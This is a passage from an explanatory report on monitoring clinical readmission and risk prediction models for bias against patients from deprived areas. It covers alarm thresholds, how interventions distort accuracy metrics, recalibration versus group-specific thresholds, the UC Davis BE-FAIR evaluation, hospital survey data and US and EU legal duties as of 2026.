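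| Alarm level | Shifts detected | Average delay | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

At the middle level, the average delay was 2.5 windows, so about 3,000 patients received scores from the faulty model before anyone knew. The average excludes shifts that the alarm never detected.

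The errors clustered by cohort and varied little by disease. At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. Those seven were missed at every level. A hospital that tunes its alarm on one population could therefore get many false alarms, or miss real shifts, in another.

The cohort with the missed shifts had the noisiest baseline, so its alarm level was the highest under the rule. The cohort with the false alarms had a low and variable baseline. These errors probably arose partly because eight windows are too few to estimate a baseline. With a standard deviation of about 0.05, an average of eight windows is typically off by 0.018, more than three times the allowance of 0.005. If the baseline is too low by that much, the sum grows by 0.013 per window on average even when nothing has changed.

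Three cohorts are weak evidence of how alarms behave in general, and because the data are synthetic, the detection rates don't carry over to a hospital. The advice *KAISEN* draws from them still seems sound. A hospital should decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm, set the alarm level on its own past data, and set it again when its population changes.

### When help makes the model look worse

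An alarm can also go off because the hospital's programme works. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 affluent and 1,000 deprived patients, and 100 in each group would return within 30 days without help. In each group, the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return. Nurses phone the flagged patients. The calls prevent half of the returns among affluent patients but only a quarter among deprived patients, who more often lack transport or money for medicines.

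| | Either group, without calls | Affluent group, with calls | Deprived group, with calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who return | 60 of 900 | 60 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 60% | 75% | 67% |

The model is the same in all three columns. Each patient whom the nurses kept out of hospital now counts as a false alarm, so the positive predictive value falls. The false negative rate rises because a smaller share of the remaining readmissions are among flagged patients. The monitor also shows an 8-point gap in favour of the deprived group, although that group benefited less from the calls. Raising the threshold for deprived patients to close that gap would take calls away from the group that still has more readmissions (90 against 80).

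Staff can affect the inputs too. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes models that include vital-sign checks as predictors. An alert may lead nurses to check a patient more often, and the extra checks may change the score. The article also notes that comparing results before and after launch can't separate the model's effect from trends already under way.

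A randomised trial can measure whether a whole early-warning system helps patients. The CONCERN trial randomised clusters of patients to test a system built on nurses' records, and found that mortality fell by 35.6% and length of stay by 11.2%. Such a trial can also measure accuracy if the software calculates scores for the control patients but hides them from staff, because alerts don't alter those patients' outcomes.

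Few hospitals can run a trial every year, but many flag more patients than their support program has places for. If 100 patients qualify for 70 places, the hospital can draw lots and use the outcomes of the other 30 to estimate the risk without help. If 12 of the 30 return to the hospital, the flag still identifies patients with a risk of about 40%. Thirty patients would have gone without help anyway, but a lottery prevents the hospital from putting the sickest first. Thirty patients are also too few for comparing subgroups, so the hospital would have to combine several rounds first.

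A cheaper option is to run the model for some months before launch without showing clinicians its predictions. This gives a baseline unaffected by the model's use but can't reveal faults that develop later. Analysts can also record who received help and estimate what would have happened without it, but only if they know why some patients got help and others didn't.

A hospital should at least track readmissions among all patients in each group, flagged or not, and the share of flagged patients who received the help. In the example, these figures show that the real problem is that the calls work less well for deprived patients.

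### Responding to a confirmed gap

Once the hospital has ruled out data faults and the effects of its own programme, it has to find the cause. *KAISEN* includes a test intended to distinguish a faulty model from faulty labels. The test classified all 144 simulated cases correctly when the researchers specified which inputs were misleading. When they specified unrelated inputs instead, it identified none of 48 faulty models, reporting no material disparity in 36 and classifying the other 12 as label faults. When both faults were present, it classified 21 runs as model faults and 27 as label faults. Hospitals seldom know which inputs are misleading, so such a test can suggest where to look, but reviewing patients' charts is safer.

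If the model's predicted risks are wrong for one group, developers can recalibrate them for that group. Suppose a score is a fifth too low for deprived patients, so that a true risk of 10% appears as 8%, and the clinic flags patients who score 10% or more. Multiplying deprived patients' scores by 1.25 corrects this. Lowering the threshold for deprived patients to 8% would flag the same people, but doctors would still see scores that are too low.

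Group-specific thresholds can also be set to equalise error rates. *KAISEN* compared this approach with recalibrating each group, using held-out patients. The thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates between groups in all 48 runs, from an average of 0.51 to 0.22. Recalibration narrowed the gap in 19 runs, widened it in 28 and left it unchanged in one, although it improved calibration in 33.

This comparison favours the thresholds because the researchers chose them to shrink the gap they then measured, while recalibration aims only at correct risks. The result is useful mainly as a warning that better calibration is not evidence of a narrower error gap, or vice versa. Recalibration is usually the better choice when a flag leads to care that suits the patient's own risk. Thresholds that equalise errors are easier to defend when the hospital is allocating a scarce service and has decided that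 each group should have an equal chance of being found.

Both corrections depend on knowing each patient's group when the model is used, so patients without an address need a default group. Both also shift capacity between groups. If a programme has 500 places, lowering the threshold for deprived patients means raising it for everyone else.

Neither helps when the label is wrong. If the records omit a third of deprived patients' illness, recalibrating to them would make the predictions reproduce that omission more exactly. The hospital then needs a new label and a new model, which take months of work. In the meantime, it can stop using a low score as a reason not to act.

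When a gap between subgroups comes from incomplete patient records, the hospital needs to collect more data, for example by linking records from other clinics or asking patients about earlier illnesses, which also takes time. A gap based on only a few cases also calls for more data before anyone changes the model, although a hospital shouldn't wait if a missed case could be fatal.

Withdrawing the model is the quickest response, but a hospital should compare it with what staff would do without the model. If doctors alone would overlook even more poor patients, withdrawal makes things worse. A hospital can also withdraw the model in part. For example, staff could keep using high scores to offer help, and review deprived patients with low scores by hand.

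### An assessment at UC Davis

A team at UC Davis Health spent two years building BE-FAIR, a procedure for checking and correcting prediction models. The team met every two months and included specialists in population health, equity and information technology. Gupta and colleagues then applied BE-FAIR to the health system's own model, which uses 31 predictors. Care managers review patients who score 60 or more and offer them support if their doctor agrees.

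The evaluation compared 114,311 patients by race and ethnicity, gender, and the Healthy Places Index, a Californian neighbourhood score in which higher means healthier. The table shows the results for unplanned hospital stays at the threshold of 60.

| Neighbourhoods | Had a stay within a year | False negative rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least healthy quarter | 6.9% | 54% | 10% | 26% |
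| Second quarter | 4.7% | 61% | 7% | 21% |
| Third quarter | 3.8% | 67% | 6% | 19% |
| Healthiest quarter | 3.0% | 73% | 4% | 18% |

The model misses the smallest share of cases in the poorest neighbourhoods, as did the Maryland and Florida readmission models. In the calibration results, however, the odds of a hospital stay at a given score were about 1.2 times as high in the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods as in the healthiest, so the model underestimates risk in poor neighbourhoods relative to rich ones. It still catches a larger share of cases in poor neighbourhoods because so many of their residents have high scores.

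The model underestimates risk in the poorest areas only relative to other areas. The developers trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without an event, so its predicted risks were much too high for everyone, but less so in the poorest areas. If the ratio of 1.2 also holds near the threshold, a patient from the least healthy quarter with a score of 56 has the same risk as a patient from the healthiest quarter with a score of 60. Patients from the least healthy quarter with scores between 56 and 60 would then have missed outreach that others at equal risk could get.

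The neighbourhood pattern held only partly for race and ethnicity. Black patients had the highest rate of hospital stays (8.9%), and the model missed 49% of their stays, against 61% for white patients. But Hispanic patients had a slightly higher rate than white patients (4.9% against 4.4%), and the model missed 65% of their stays. Higher prevalence can't explain the higher miss rate for Hispanic patients, so it is a better sign of a fault in the model than the larger gap between neighbourhoods. Calibration did not differ between men and women.

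The team kept the threshold at 60 because, Gupta and colleagues explain, it reduced potential bias for some groups and made full use of the outreach staff. The changes they describe were to the work around the model. Staff phoned patients at different times of the month, learned how discrimination affects patients' trust, and recorded data more consistently for patients with memory problems. The changes are sensible, but they leave the underestimate in place, and Gupta and colleagues claim better fairness without reporting whether more patients from poor areas then received support.

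The evaluation team excluded 31,470 patients (21.6%) who were missing a risk score, gender, race or neighbourhood score. It found no substantive differences between them and the remaining patients, but the excluded group includes everyone without an address.

Still, the study is one of the few to report calibration and error rates by neighbourhood for a model in use. Gupta and colleagues estimate that a part-time statistical analyst could do the same elsewhere, including for models bought from vendors.

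### How many US hospitals test for bias

US hospitals report in a yearly survey whether they check their predictive models. In 2023, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a University of Minnesota research brief on 2,425 hospitals. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals with such models, the share that tested for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, and 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after launch.

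These percentages count hospitals that check all or most of their models. The share that checks at least some for bias barely moved, from 73% to 74%, so the rise came from hospitals that were already checking some models and began checking more. Another 21% didn't know whether their models were checked for bias. Since about 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, roughly four in ten of all hospitals tested all or most of their models for bias.

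That count is probably too high, because hospitals report on themselves, only about half responded, and the question doesn't specify which groups to compare or how. A hospital that once compared men with women could answer yes. Nearly three quarters of hospitals with models named more than one body as accountable for evaluating them, which may mean that review is thorough or that nobody in particular has to act.

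Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to evaluate their models. Hospitals that serve mostly poor patients tend to have less of both, so the patients most at risk from a faulty model may be at the hospitals least able to detect the fault. The American Hospital Association (2026), which runs the survey, is asking about AI again this year. It has also brought back its questions on whether hospitals record patients' social needs as structured data, which they would need to monitor subgroups defined more finely than by insurance or postcode.

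Even large evaluations often leave out social position. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It found that performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group, and that none of the four characteristics had a marked effect of its own. It doesn't report results by income, insurance or neighbourhood. The four characteristics it checked are close to those protected by American antidiscrimination law, which may be one reason auditors choose them.

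### Legal duties in late 2026

The main US rule is section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, but does not list income, insurance or neighbourhood (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*).

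The rule covers any provider that receives Medicare payments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a listed trait and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Most clinical models use age, so most fall under the duty. But income is not a listed trait, so the rule would not require a hospital to close a gap between income groups unless the gap also appeared between groups defined by a listed trait.

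The rule defines this duty loosely. A letter from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, adds that HHS does not say how often a provider must assess a tool. The rule's definition of a tool includes paper scores as well as software but leaves out scheduling tools. Software that double-books patients who are likely to miss appointments is therefore outside the rule, although it can make poor patients wait longer.

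Section 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the gender identity provisions of the Section 1557 rules, but a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest of the rules still apply.

A later change may matter more for deprivation. On 23 July 2026, HHS (2026) announced the end of "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The earlier regulations covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the new rule took effect immediately, without the usual public comment.

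Title VI has never prohibited discrimination based on poverty. But under the disparate-impact standard, patients had an argument against a neutral-looking variable, such as ZIP code, if it mainly harmed Black patients. Without that standard, they would have to show intent, which is hard when a regression selected the variable. The new rule amended the Title VI regulations rather than section 92.210, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how far HHS would still pursue an unintended racial gap in a clinical tool.

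Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to tell hospitals about the predictive tools they supply, including whether a tool uses social data and how its developer checked it for fairness. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping these disclosures as part of a large cut to the certification programme. The proposal would remove 34 certification criteria, revise 7 and keep 19, and comments closed on 27 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *HHS Slashes Health Data Rules to Unleash Tech Innovation Wave* (2025).

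Hospitals can ask for the same information by contract. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, offers model clauses, a checklist for use before buying a tool, and a lighter version for small hospitals and those that serve the poor. The article focuses mainly on bias against Black patients, for which there is the most evidence, so a hospital would have to add insurance and neighbourhood on its own.

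The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked the public in September 2025 how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI and its "unique risks" for patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Neither document is binding, so neither requires manufacturers to report errors by income or neighbourhood.

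The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. As passed in 2024, it set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which include much clinical software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a supplier needs to check which dates apply to its product.
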